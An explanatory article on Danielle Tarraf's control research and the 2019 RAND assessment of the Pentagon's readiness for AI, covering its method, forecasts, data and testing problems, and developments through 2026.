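# Danielle Tarraf and RAND's 2019 assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI

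## Danielle Tarraf and how the study was carried out

Danielle C. Tarraf is a control theorist, a specialist in the mathematics of regulating systems that change over time. She led a 2019 study at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The study assessed how ready the US Department of Defense (DoD), or the Pentagon, was to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order of September 2025 gave the department a second title, the Department of War.

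In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress required a study of AI. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) defined DoD's AI posture as its ability to build or buy AI, test it, bring it into use and sustain it, all at scale. "At scale" meant full deployment across the department, beyond demonstrations, pilots and isolated uses. They judged DoD "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they examined, though they saw some positive signs, and they made 11 recommendations. In a shorter summary published in January 2021, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) were blunter, calling DoD "poorly positioned" on every dimension.

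### Career and control research

Tarraf earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at the American University of Beirut and a master's degree and doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After postdoctoral posts at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, she joined the electrical and computer engineering faculty at Johns Hopkins University. Her later work at RAND for DoD and the Department of Homeland Security covered decisions under uncertainty and defense technologies such as autonomy, communication networks and electronic warfare, according to a biography hosted by GovExec, a publisher for federal officials. *Danielle Tarraf*, a short profile from the XPRIZE foundation, dates her doctorate to 2006 and lists two early-career awards, from the National Science Foundation in 2010 and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 2011.

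Some of her academic research concerns control with coarse information. A controller may have only a few possible sensor readings and commands to work with, while the system it regulates has infinitely many internal states. In *A Control-Oriented Notion of Finite State Approximation*, Tarraf (2011) proposed designing the controller using a simplified model of the system. This model combines a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, with a bound on the error that the simplification introduces.

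The designer writes the goal as a condition on a running sum:

[ρ(r(0)) − μ(v(0))] + [ρ(r(1)) − μ(v(1))] + … + [ρ(r(T)) − μ(v(T))]

Here t counts time steps and T is the latest step. The signal r(t) is the outside influence on the plant at step t, such as a disturbance, and v(t) is the output by which the designer judges performance. The function ρ assigns a number to the outside influence, and μ assigns one to the performance output. The controlled plant meets the goal if the sum stays above some fixed number as T grows. For example, if μ measures how far the plant is from its target, the total deviation may exceed the allowance that ρ gives for disturbances, but only by a finite amount.

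Together, the machine and its error term must reproduce every sequence of commands and readings that the plant can produce. They must also score no better than the plant at each step, so the plant's sum can never drop below theirs. Tarraf proved that a controller that meets the goal on the machine for every error within the bound therefore also meets it on the real plant, a guarantee that comes from the design and does not depend on trials.

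Tarraf's later paper, *An Input-Output Construction of Finite State ρ/μ Approximations for Control Design* (2013), gives a method for building the machine. It covers plants with no outside influence, so ρ drops out and the running total of μ(v(t)) only has to stay below some bound. Each state of the machine records the last few pairs of command and reading, and at every step the newest pair replaces the oldest. The record narrows down the internal states that the plant could be in. The designer uses these to choose a possible next reading as the machine's prediction, and assumes the worst performance that any of those states allows.

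The number of records grows quickly with the length of the memory. With a heater that is on or off, a sensor that reads hot or cold, and a memory of three steps, there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of commands, and each can go with one to eight sequences of readings. The machine therefore has between 8 and 64 full records, plus a few states for starting up and for impossible combinations. With a memory of ten steps, the range is 1,024 to 1,048,576. Tarraf called the recipe conceptual and did not address how much computing it would require. In practice, the designer starts with a short memory and lengthens it only if the search for a controller fails.

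### How the study came about

The authorization act became law on August 13, 2018. Its Section 238 told the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and to make one senior official responsible for it. Under Section 238(e) that official had a year to complete a study of AI and report to the defense committees of Congress. The study had to review advances in AI that mattered to the armed forces, and DoD's "competitiveness" in the field. Congress also wanted recommendations on a long list of subjects:

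- how to organize DoD for AI
- how to educate, recruit and retain talented people
- how to get the most from investments in research and from commercial progress
- department-wide data standards and incentives to share training data
- work with other federal agencies
- changes to the law, including changes in how Congress funds DoD's AI work

In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a DoD-funded research center, for an independent assessment in the spirit of that clause. Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD had created earlier that year and would make the focal point of its AI strategy. The JAIC sponsored the study, which would also assess the JAIC itself. DoD named Shanahan as the senior official the act called for only in October 2019, after the study's interviews had ended.

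On January 11, 2019, three weeks after work began, the study's principal investigator and other RAND staff met the congressional staffers who had drafted the provision. According to Tarraf and colleagues, the staffers asked for an inward look at whether DoD was set up properly to build and buy AI. They wanted this even though the word "competitiveness" in the act seems to imply a comparison with rival powers, and the 2018 National Defense Strategy had made long-term competition with China and Russia DoD's main concern. They already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their possible military uses and did not want another, though they would welcome some "myth busting." They also asked for an approach that others could reuse to assess DoD's readiness for different technologies. The JAIC agreed that the study should look inward.

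Under this guidance, "significantly challenged" describes how DoD measured up to the demands of using AI across a very large organization. The RAND team did not compare it with rival militaries, which might have done better or worse on the same test. A reader who takes Section 238(e) literally would expect that comparison. DoD's 2018 reviews of its nuclear and cyber posture had concentrated on threats and rivals, so they offered no ready model for assessing the department itself.

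The sponsor excluded only one large subject outright, ethical principles. DoD had already assigned that work to the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, which approved a set of proposed principles on October 31, 2019. The RAND report was originally due on August 13, 2019, exactly one year after the act became law. At DoD's request, the deadline was moved to November 26, which gave the team, by its own count, nine months of effective study time.

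### Six dimensions of posture

The team began by asking how well DoD could build or acquire, test, transition into use and sustain a broad family of technologies at scale. This question let the researchers avoid choosing a definition of AI. The act contained one definition but, in the same section, required the Secretary of Defense to produce another, and the people the team interviewed did not agree on a definition.

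Tarraf and colleagues then divided the question into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Organization | Vision, strategy and resources at the top of DoD; which offices exist and what authority each one has |
| Advancement | Research, development and prototypes, and the methods for checking that a system is sound |
| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining finished technology; rewriting doctrine and procedures to make good use of it |
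| Innovation | The internal culture, and the routes by which outside ideas and people reach DoD |
| Data | Data as a resource, the rules for collecting and using it, and the computing and storage behind it |
| Talent | The skills DoD needs, and how it recruits, keeps and develops the people who have them |

Only the data dimension is specific to AI. The other five would serve equally well for another technology, as the staffers had asked.

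The team stated openly that their framework assumed AI would transform DoD's work, and that the department should therefore aim to spread it widely rather than adopt a few AI-enabled tools where they proved useful. They based this assumption on the wording of Section 238 and a recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board. A reader who doubts it can still use much of the report, since poor data or weak testing would hamper even a modest program. But the team's overall verdict judged DoD against a goal that they did not set out to examine.

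### The interviews

Most of the evidence came from interviews: 68 with government officials (59 of them within DoD), 25 with people in industry and nine with academics. The researchers looked for leaders whose work matched each of the six dimensions, and tried to reach people of similar rank and role in each of the armed services. They also interviewed researchers and program managers at the military's basic research organizations. Among the combatant commands, which direct military operations, the list of organizations includes only Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The evidence from inside DoD therefore comes mostly from people who plan, fund, buy or develop technology, and much less from those who would use it in combat.

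The selection outside government was deliberately varied. The academics worked at seven universities. Six were chosen for their highly ranked graduate programs and large AI laboratories, and the seventh, Cornell Tech, because its graduate program combines technology with business. The companies included Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir, as well as four large defense contractors and two consulting firms.

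The team added three investment banks and two hospitals because it saw parallels with DoD. Banks use AI for many purposes, and DoD might use it for anything from office work to weapon systems. Hospitals often run a mix of computer systems from different contractors, and some have centers where AI researchers work alongside doctors. Both the banks and the hospitals had to fit AI into existing work, which made their situation closer to DoD's than a software company's would be.

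Each interview lasted about an hour. At least two researchers attended, one to take notes. They brought prepared questions but were free to depart from them as the conversation developed. A RAND survey specialist had checked the questions to make sure none could be answered with just yes or no. Interviews outside DoD started later than those inside, so that the team would know which of DoD's problems to ask about.

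To encourage frankness, the team made no recordings and promised not to identify or quote anyone, or to attribute a remark to a person or an organization. These rules made it easier for officials to criticize their own department. They also mean that readers can see the names of the organizations but cannot tell which of them complained about what.

The team used software to sort several hundred pages of notes into a tree of topics built around the six dimensions. The main interviewer first marked the passages that belonged to each dimension. One lead researcher per dimension then applied its finer labels across every interview. Tarraf and colleagues point out that this avoided any concern about different people applying the labels differently. However, no second person independently labeled the same passages to check the results.

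The team rarely reports how many officials expressed a given view, so it is often hard to tell a majority view from a common complaint. "Some" usually means that a theme came up in several interviews, and "one" refers to a single opinion that the team found interesting.

### Case studies and the spending review

To set against the interviews, the team wrote six histories of how DoD had dealt with new technology:

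- DoD's earlier work on AI
- software development in DoD
- its preparations for cyber conflict
- the offset strategy, which used advanced technology to make up for an opponent's larger forces
- the spread of unmanned aircraft
- Big Safari, an Air Force program that adapts aircraft quickly for special missions

RAND colleagues suggested candidates for the case histories, and the team chose six that it could finish in the time available and that together touched all of the dimensions. Authors received guidance on avoiding bias and were told to look for critical as well as favorable sources. The team did not compare the cases with one another, because they differed too much and because it had started without a theory to test. The histories can therefore suggest lessons or illustrate problems, but they cannot show that a particular way of organizing DoD caused a technology to succeed.

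The only quantitative part of the study was a review of DoD's spending on AI. It used program-level figures that the Pentagon's cost assessment office had collected for the 2019 and 2020 budgets, and it examined how much DoD was investing, over what period and in what kinds of work. Its method, findings and recommendations are in an annex that is not public. Outsiders can therefore assess the interviews and histories at least in part, but they cannot check how well the team's view of DoD's commitments matches the spending figures.

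### How far the method can carry the verdict

Tarraf and colleagues openly acknowledge that they used a good deal of judgement to turn this material into findings. They treated every recurring theme as important, sometimes gave weight to a rarer one, and decided whether popular opinions were correct. When many interviewees confused the checking of AI systems with the checking of ordinary software, the team overruled them, drawing on expertise that ran from control theory and machine learning to acquisition and personnel management. That was a good use of expertise, but it means the findings are partly the researchers' own views. The account of the method also gives no scoring scale that would let someone else repeat the grading, so "significantly challenged" is best read as the considered opinion of a well-informed group.

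DoD officials often agreed about the obstacles they faced, but they disagreed much more about the remedies, sometimes within a single office. The interviews therefore support the report's account of the obstacles more broadly than its 11 recommendations, for which the team relied more on outside examples and its own judgement. Three reviewers inside RAND and one outside it, former Pentagon head of acquisition Frank Kendall, read the report before publication.

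The team warned of possible sample bias, since the final list of interviewees depended partly on who was available and willing to talk. This affected industry most, where the team had wanted a wider range of interviewees. The list does not include Google, by then one of the leading companies in deep learning. The team also left out the national laboratories, the research centers that work mainly for the government, and the intelligence agencies, any of which might have had relevant experience of adopting AI under secrecy rules like DoD's. It did speak to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for those agencies. The team had nine months to cover six dimensions and accepted that it could not study any of them in depth.

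The main text of the report dates the first government interview to April 3, 2019, but the appendix on method dates it to February 27. Both date the last one to August 29. Either way, the evidence from officials describes DoD as it was in the first eight months of 2019, and Tarraf and colleagues cautioned that some of its AI initiatives might already have changed by the time the report appeared.

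## Which military uses AI was ready for, and the data it needed

The RAND team judged that AI's readiness depended on the conditions in which DoD wanted to use it. Tarraf and colleagues compared two jobs for image-recognition software. One was finding cats in photographs from the web, working from the Pentagon with a large public collection of labeled pictures. The other was finding missile launchers on a battlefield in satellite images, in real time. The team considered the first feasible in 2019 but thought the second might not be, even though the two look like much the same task to a user.

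### A scale of military uses

Tarraf and colleagues described each use of AI by four factors:

- control over the environment in which people develop and use the system
- resources, meaning data, computing power and communication bandwidth
- tempo, or how fast the system must produce an answer, from days or hours to real time
- the consequences of failure, including whether people can recover from an error

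The four factors are independent in principle but tend to vary together in practice. A system in combat usually faces an uncontrolled environment, limited computing power, little time and serious consequences for errors. The team could therefore combine the factors into a single scale with three overlapping categories.

Enterprise AI, the easiest kind, does office-like work such as managing health records at military hospitals. The setting is controlled and usually inside the United States. Data and computing power are plentiful, or could be, nobody needs an answer within seconds, and staff can usually correct a mistake before it does lasting damage.

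Operational AI, at the other end, works in fast, contested settings where an opponent may be trying to make it fail. The team put the Aegis combat system in this category. Navy warships use Aegis to track and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles.

Mission-support AI lies between the two. The team's main example was Project Maven, a DoD program that uses machine learning to help people analyze large amounts of drone video. Maven combines conditions from both categories because the drones film in a war zone, where DoD has limited control, but the processing takes place in the United States.

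Tarraf and colleagues called this layout useful but imperfect, and their example of health records shows why. If a record omits a drug allergy, the patient could die, even in a calm, well-equipped hospital. In such a case, the four separate factors are a better guide than the category.

### The forecast

The team estimated how long it would take for each category to be used at scale. In their 2021 summary, Tarraf and colleagues counted that time from 2019.

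| Category | Typical use | Time to use at scale | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Health records | Up to five years | By 2024 |
| Mission-support AI | Analysis of drone video | Five to ten years for most uses | 2024 to 2029 |
| Operational AI | Weapon systems | More than ten years for most uses | After 2029 |

The forecast in the last row applied to newer techniques, above all deep learning, and not to the older automation in weapons such as Aegis, which was already in service in 2019.

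The team offered these periods as a rule of thumb, using five-year windows because companies commonly plan that way. They assumed "adequate investments" in all three categories from 2019 onward but gave no public figure for what would be adequate, which makes the condition hard to check. Besides the AI systems themselves, the money had to cover data storage and networks, testing, and basic research not aimed at a particular product.

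Tarraf and colleagues expected some individual systems to arrive sooner, even in the operational category. They thought this was most likely in digital fields such as electronic warfare, and where a system that sometimes fails is better than none. They also warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict. In the late 1990s, most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, the technique behind deep learning. A small group revived interest in them around 2006, and by 2019 they accounted for most of the progress that had attracted DoD's attention.

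The team expected enterprise AI to be ready first because companies already sold working products for similar tasks, so they advised the JAIC to begin there. They cautioned that DoD would still have to choose its priorities, decide what to buy and what to build, retrain staff and persuade them to change how they worked. Even the promise of savings might not persuade a DoD office to adopt AI, because an office that spends less than its budget can lose the unspent money.

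### Why the harder uses would take longer

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. During training, a developer supplies labeled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "not truck," and a computer adjusts the network until its answers fit the labels. In the next stage, inference, the network looks for similar patterns in new data.

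Tarraf and colleagues gave three main reasons why this technology was not ready for most military work outside the office. First, it was brittle. A network that did well in a demonstration could fail when its input changed slightly, and researchers had produced many "adversarial examples," inputs deliberately altered in small ways to make a network give a wrong answer. Such attacks are more likely against a military system than against a program that sorts holiday photographs, because a military opponent has a strong reason to attempt them. DoD also lacked reliable methods for testing such systems.

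Companies had also tuned the technology to their own needs. A commercial image classifier needs retraining as its data change, sometimes every few days or even hours, and its makers usually assume that it can connect to a distant data center to do this. A unit in combat may lack that connection, and it may have too few pictures of enemy equipment to train on. The team was unsure whether artificially generated data could make up for the shortage.

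Finally, deep learning was "somewhat artisanal." Developers often built a network by hand for one application, and even if it worked well there, it might not work for another. In a footnote, the team wrote that transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from one task to help with another, might eventually ease the problem but was still a matter of research.

### Precision and recall

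Companies and armed forces may also want different things from the same software. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told Congress in December 2018 that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. Tarraf and colleagues illustrated the difference with software that helps analysts find missile launchers in satellite images. The two measures are:

precision = real launchers flagged ÷ all objects flagged

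recall = real launchers flagged ÷ all real launchers in the images

Suppose a set of images contains 100 launchers. The software scores each object on how closely it resembles a launcher and flags every object above a threshold. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Objects flagged | Real launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
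| High | 50 | 48 | 52 | 96% | 48% |
| Low | 400 | 95 | 5 | 24% | 95% |

The high threshold suits a search engine, because someone looking for a soup recipe reads the first few results and loses nothing if the engine leaves out thousands of others. An intelligence analyst would usually prefer the low threshold. It produces 305 false alarms, but if each flagged object takes a minute to check, the whole list takes less than seven hours. The high threshold would save almost six of those hours but miss 47 more launchers.

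This preference assumes that a person checks the results. If a weapon fired at everything the software flagged, each false alarm could become an attack on a fuel truck or a farm building, and precision would matter at least as much as recall. The mismatch is also easier to fix than the others the team described. An operator can often lower the threshold, but that won't supply missing training data or a connection to a data center.

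### The state of DoD's data

Deep learning typically needs large amounts of clean, labeled data, and DoD's data were poor enough to hold back even enterprise AI. Poor data quality and availability had been a main obstacle for both Project Maven and a JAIC prototype meant to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

DoD often did not keep its data. Storage space was scarce, and limited bandwidth made it hard to move sensor readings from the field to storage. Much of the software dated from a time when programs saved only what someone needed immediately. Many programs also kept a summary, such as a total, and discarded the raw readings, which removed context that a learning algorithm needs. Some information was never digitized.

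Even when data existed, the people who held them often resisted sharing them. Some saw data as a source of influence or wanted to protect their work from oversight, while others feared that another office would suffer a security breach. Security clearances and other procedures added long delays, which especially discouraged new recruits. People with the right contacts could sometimes get around these obstacles, but only haphazardly.

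Different systems were often incompatible, even when they served the same function. Leaders sometimes received conflicting values for the same quantity, which made them less willing to trust DoD's data or to use data in decisions at all.

Other data were hard to understand. Tarraf and colleagues gave the example of an Army database that lists the number of tanks at a facility without specifying whether the figure covers working tanks, those assigned to a particular unit, or every tank on the site. A program that used the figure to predict demand for spare parts could be badly wrong, and more computing power would not reveal the mistake. DoD had no central tool for finding what data existed or what they meant, so staff had to ask around.

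In theory DoD owns the data it generates, but ownership becomes unclear once an outside vendor has processed them into a new form. DoD might then have to keep paying that vendor to use its own data. It might also be unable to combine data held by different vendors, or to reuse them for another purpose.

The team's main recommendation on data, S-3, was that DoD should treat data as a critical resource, keep improving how it collects and prepares them, and share them more widely while working out how to protect them once shared. The team wanted DoD to collect data at every opportunity and thought this would require a change of culture at all levels, perhaps led by a few visible projects that showed the benefit. They offered little detail on how to reconcile sharing with security, although an office can reasonably worry that data it shares will be breached elsewhere.

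The accompanying recommendation, T-7, was that DoD's chief data officer release selected data sets to outside AI researchers. This recommendation is unqualified in the report's summary, but in the full chapter the officer should only "consider" the release. The aim was to encourage new ideas and attract talented people to DoD, and the data did not have to concern critical missions. Allowing noncritical data makes the proposal safer but reduces its direct military value, since the data DoD can most easily publish are unlikely to be the data its hardest problems require.

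Access remained a problem in 2026. In October DoD began a pilot program that uses AI to help manage classified and other sensitive information. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that officials wrote in a memo that outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information had caused "dysfunction" and endangered the department's mission. The RAND team had focused more on people's security clearances, whereas the memo dealt with how information is classified, but both can keep data from people who could use them. The memo shows how DoD's own officials see the problem, but they wrote it in support of a new program, so it carries less weight than an independent audit would. It also does not establish whether DoD now stores its data better or describes them more clearly.

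### Enterprise AI since 2019

Judging the forecast requires distinguishing a fielded system, which at least some units use in their real work, from one fielded at scale. Tarraf and colleagues did not give a number for "at scale," so any verdict depends partly on the threshold one chooses.

Office use of AI became widespread, but probably later than the team expected. In January 2025, just after the five-year period ended, about 80,000 people in DoD were using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. That was under 3% of a workforce of three million. In December 2025 DoD introduced GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used it, and about 500,000 seemed to be using generative AI almost every day. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave these figures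 at a conference, and Harper (2026) reported them in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave an even higher figure the same week, also relying on a senior official. The two counts conflict, because a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. Either would be more than half of the workforce.

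The early figure may make DoD look further behind than it was, since it leaves out older kinds of AI that offices could have been using in 2024. The later figures could overstate DoD's progress. The RAND team had in mind AI built into systems for finance, personnel and health records, which doesn't include asking a chatbot to shorten an email. User counts also don't measure whether the work has improved.

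Much of the growth came from general-purpose language models, and the team's claim that each application tends to need its own model became outdated. A developer trains such a model on a very wide range of material, and users can then give it new tasks by writing instructions. Mazol contrasted these models with the "homebrew, bespoke models" that DoD had used before, some of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The footnote on transfer learning was right about the direction of change, but Tarraf and colleagues did not expect it soon enough to affect their forecast.

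These models also let DoD avoid part of its data problem. Their developers had already trained them, largely on material from outside the department, so DoD could use them to draft and summarize before it had cleaned up its own records. But a model asked how many tanks are ready for use still depends on the count in DoD's database.

The team's concern about scarce resources still applies to work far from a data center, and computing power has become a constraint even in offices. Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that the department did not have enough capacity. He wanted models of the right size and scope for each job, to reduce the cost of inference. In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues had said that training needs extensive computing power and inference much less. But inference also becomes expensive when hundreds of thousands of people use a large model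 every day, which gives DoD a reason to keep some smaller, more specialized models.

### Maven's growth

Project Maven's growth fits the forecast of five to ten years for mission-support AI fairly well. The Maven Smart System, which is named after it, is a software platform from Palantir, one of the companies the RAND team interviewed. By September 2026, more than 100,000 DoD personnel were using the system, according to an official Harper (2026) cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps expanded its license on October 1 and made the system available to all its commands, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

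The platform has spread from mission support, where it helps people analyze drone video, into enterprise work. It now supports logistics, military readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley has also said it replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

Maven is widely used, but 100,000 people are only about 3% of DoD's workforce. They may be a large or small share of the people whose jobs call for it. Some may use the platform for budgets and never for image recognition, so the total is a weak measure of how much Maven is used for the task DoD created it to do. Moving several systems onto one platform should reduce the incompatibility that the RAND team found, but it also makes the old question of who owns processed data more important, because so much now depends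 on one vendor.

### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The forecast for most operational AI extends beyond 2029, so it is too early to judge it. DoD is trying to move faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters and speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems.

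In a November 30 memo, the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command gave October 1, 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. They planned to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but the officials wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

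Vincent described the plan as part of an effort to solve technical and structural problems that have kept the armed forces from adopting affordable drones in large numbers. DoD has therefore fielded drones, but not yet as many cheap ones as it wants. The number of drones would be a poor measure of operational AI, because a person can fly a drone remotely with little or no AI on board.

Cheap drones could still become one of the early exceptions that Tarraf and colleagues allowed for. Losing a cheap drone with no crew may be acceptable, and an unreliable one may be better than none. But an attack on the wrong target would be as serious as with any other weapon. If the command opens on schedule, DoD will have a headquarters in October 2027, but large-scale use of AI in combat would still have to follow.

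## Testing and verifying military AI

Weak testing was one of the main reasons operational AI was still far off in 2019. Tarraf and colleagues judged existing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications," above all in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people. Civilian users of AI had the same problem, but DoD depends heavily on safety-critical systems.

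The government technical experts the RAND team interviewed largely agreed that testing AI was a serious unsolved problem, and the point came up in 16 interviews. Only one expert thought DoD should take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee. Another suspected that the large AI companies had better methods and kept them secret, but the companies the team spoke to described the problem the same way.

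The team used VVT&E to mean verification, validation, testing and evaluation. The exact meanings of these terms vary between fields, but engineers commonly distinguish them roughly as follows.

| Activity | Question it answers | Who relies on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system match its specification? | Designers |
| Validation | Is that specification right for the job? | Designers |
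| Testing | How does the system behave in trials? | Managers, users and operators |
| Evaluation | Are the results good enough? | Managers, users and operators |

For software meant to find trucks in drone video, verification might confirm that it processes each frame within the time the specification allows. Validation might reveal that the specification covers only daylight, although the drones also fly at night. Testers would run the software on new video and count the trucks it finds, and evaluators would judge whether that count is high enough for the analysts who depend on the software.

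DoD already tested new systems at two stages. Developmental testing helps engineers improve a design, and operational testing shows whether the finished system works in realistic conditions. Tarraf and colleagues also wanted checks during early research, while the technology is still being developed.

### Why existing methods fell short

Engineers usually check a safety-critical control system by mathematical proof or extensive simulation. A proof can show that the system will stay within safe limits in every situation the mathematics describes. Tarraf's control research produced guarantees of this kind. But such proofs rarely scale to large systems, because the number of situations to cover grows too quickly.

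Simulation copes better with size, but it is hard to know how much confidence the results justify. A standard calculation shows why. Suppose the true chance of failure on each mission is p, and the system completes n simulated missions without failing. If the missions are independent and typical of real ones, the probability of that clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system completes n test missions without failing, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 10,000 clean missions support a claim of fewer than about three failures in 10,000, while a claim of less than one failure in a million would require about three million clean missions. Missions in war are also unlikely to be typical, because an opponent looks for the situations in which the system fails.

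Both methods cover only what engineers have put into the mathematics or the simulator, so a system can pass and then fail because of dust, glare or a tactic they left out.

Testers of machine learning systems also have to check the training data. If every picture of a missile launcher in the data came from a desert, a network might learn to look for sand instead of the launcher. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve. They called checking machine learning "largely uncharted territory," and they were discussing only networks that developers train in advance. Systems that keep learning while in use, which the team considered a distant prospect, would be even harder to check.

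### More than software testing

Some interviewees treated AI testing as software testing, which the team warned strongly against. Software testing is only a small part of testing AI, and it remains an unsolved problem for programs that are very large or that programmers have repeatedly changed.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so a tester can often trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code. A neural network's behavior comes largely from its training, so the network can mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher even when the code that runs it works correctly.

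This distinction matters for judging progress in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs. This has traditionally taken experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now help write the proofs, and a computer can check each one.

This could weaken the objection that proofs about ordinary code do not scale. Military AI could benefit, because any AI system also contains conventional software that reads sensors, stores data and passes on results, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may not need to fool the neural network.

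But each proof covers only a stated property. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That property can be stated precisely because memory errors have an exact definition. Nobody has exactly defined what a missile launcher looks like in every possible image, so there is no comparable statement to prove about the network's answers.

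### What industry did instead

Companies that raised testing with the RAND team agreed that it was difficult and important. In response, they were developing engineering best practices, individually or through groups such as the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium working on how to document machine-learning systems. Some vendors could not explain to customers how their software had reached an answer, because the method was a trade secret. Three interviewees said users had to become comfortable with answers that were only probably right. Five of the seven academics with technical backgrounds were concerned about testing, and two of them said that systems were not robust and that the uncertainty in the systems' answers was hard to measure.

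Several companies offered monitoring as a practical alternative: run the system and watch it for signs of trouble. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this works only under three conditions:

- someone can detect a problem early enough
- the consequences are manageable
- taking the system offline is an option

An online shop's recommendation software can meet all three. If sales drop after an update, the shop can switch the software off and show its best-selling products while engineers look for the fault.

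Patriot, a land-based air defense system that the team classed as operational AI, would be a much harder case. Suppose a future version used a neural network to tell missiles from aircraft, and its radar detected a missile 60 kilometers away, approaching at one kilometer per second. After 20 seconds, a monitor warns the crew that the network has probably mistaken the missile for an aircraft. These figures are invented, but they show how a system could meet one condition without meeting the others. The warning may come early enough, because the missile is still 40 seconds away. But if the crew switches the network off, they must identify everything else in the sky themselves in that time, and if they leave it on, they must rely on a network that has probably just made a mistake.

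Designers could add a simpler backup to take over when the monitor raises an alarm, but someone would have to test both the backup and the handover before battle. The team did not describe how any company monitored its systems or how often monitoring caught a fault in time, so its interviews provide little evidence of how well monitoring works, even in business.

### A loop of training and fielding

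The RAND team had planned to assess the development of AI separately from its purchase and use, but combined the two after concluding that AI does not pass through these stages in order. Developers train a system, field it, gather new data and user feedback, and train it again, sometimes within hours.

Two government interviewees pointed out that testers must repeat verification, validation, testing, and evaluation after each retraining. A network retrained to recognize a new type of truck may have become worse at recognizing an old one. If developers retrain a system every week and a full set of tests takes three weeks, they will have produced three newer versions by the time the testers approve one. DoD must then retrain less often, keep using an older version, or find a much faster way to test.

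DoD's purchasing rules dated from the Cold War and suited large hardware projects. One official said that even "rapid" acquisition could take two years. Another suggested treating AI like perishable goods, since it may be outdated by the time DoD has bought it.

DoD was then introducing the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, a set of purchasing routes with different rules. Tarraf and colleagues thought the software route would probably suit AI best, but they were not sure it would work, since nobody had yet tried it. That route starts with a planning phase, followed by repeated cycles that produce a basic working product and then a version good enough to release.

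The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how well these routes support repeated testing. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared DoD's rules with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The rules for software and for urgent needs included some of these practices. The rules for major weapons and for the "middle tier," a faster route for prototypes and new equipment, mostly did not, and these two routes account for most of DoD's weapons spending. AI built into a large weapon may therefore be tested under rules that suit the weapon better than the AI. DoD fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

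Testing remains difficult when agencies buy AI. GAO interviewed officials from DoD and four other agencies and identified early testing and continuous evaluation as one of the main challenges in purchasing it.

### The recommendations

In recommendation S-2, Tarraf and colleagues urged DoD to work with industry and universities to advance the science and practice of VVT&E. They wanted the JAIC to coordinate the work and keep Congress informed. DoD's research agencies would develop the theory, the JAIC would issue guidelines, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would help set national standards. Ideally the theory would come first, but people were already using AI, so the team advised DoD to adopt the best available practices while the theory was being developed.

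In Recommendation T-5, the team said every funded AI effort should budget for VVT&E, including any essential test facilities. They meant this to make developers plan for testing from the start. The recommendation is simple to apply, but the team did not suggest an amount or a share of the total, so a program could comply by setting aside very little.

In recommendation T-6, Tarraf and colleagues called on every DoD agency to create or strengthen links between AI researchers, developers and operators. Contact between developers and users was limited or nonexistent, and research organizations often learned of each other's work through personal acquaintances. The team suggested user groups in fields such as finance or health care for enterprise AI, and a unit in each armed service to try out prototypes of mission-support and operational AI. They presented T-6 separately from their advice on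 testing, but it would help with testing too, since operators are well placed to notice when a test leaves out something they face in the field.

### Guidance since 2019

DoD has made clear progress on the practical half of S-2. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the department's operational test office set out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must examine the AI model together with the rest of the system and the people using it. Testing must keep pace with changes to the model and continue after fielding, which addresses the problem of retraining.

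The manual also requires developers to document the sources and limits of their training data. Testers keep a separate set of examples that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar conditions and can include faulty inputs, so that a network cannot pass just by handling cases like those in its training data.

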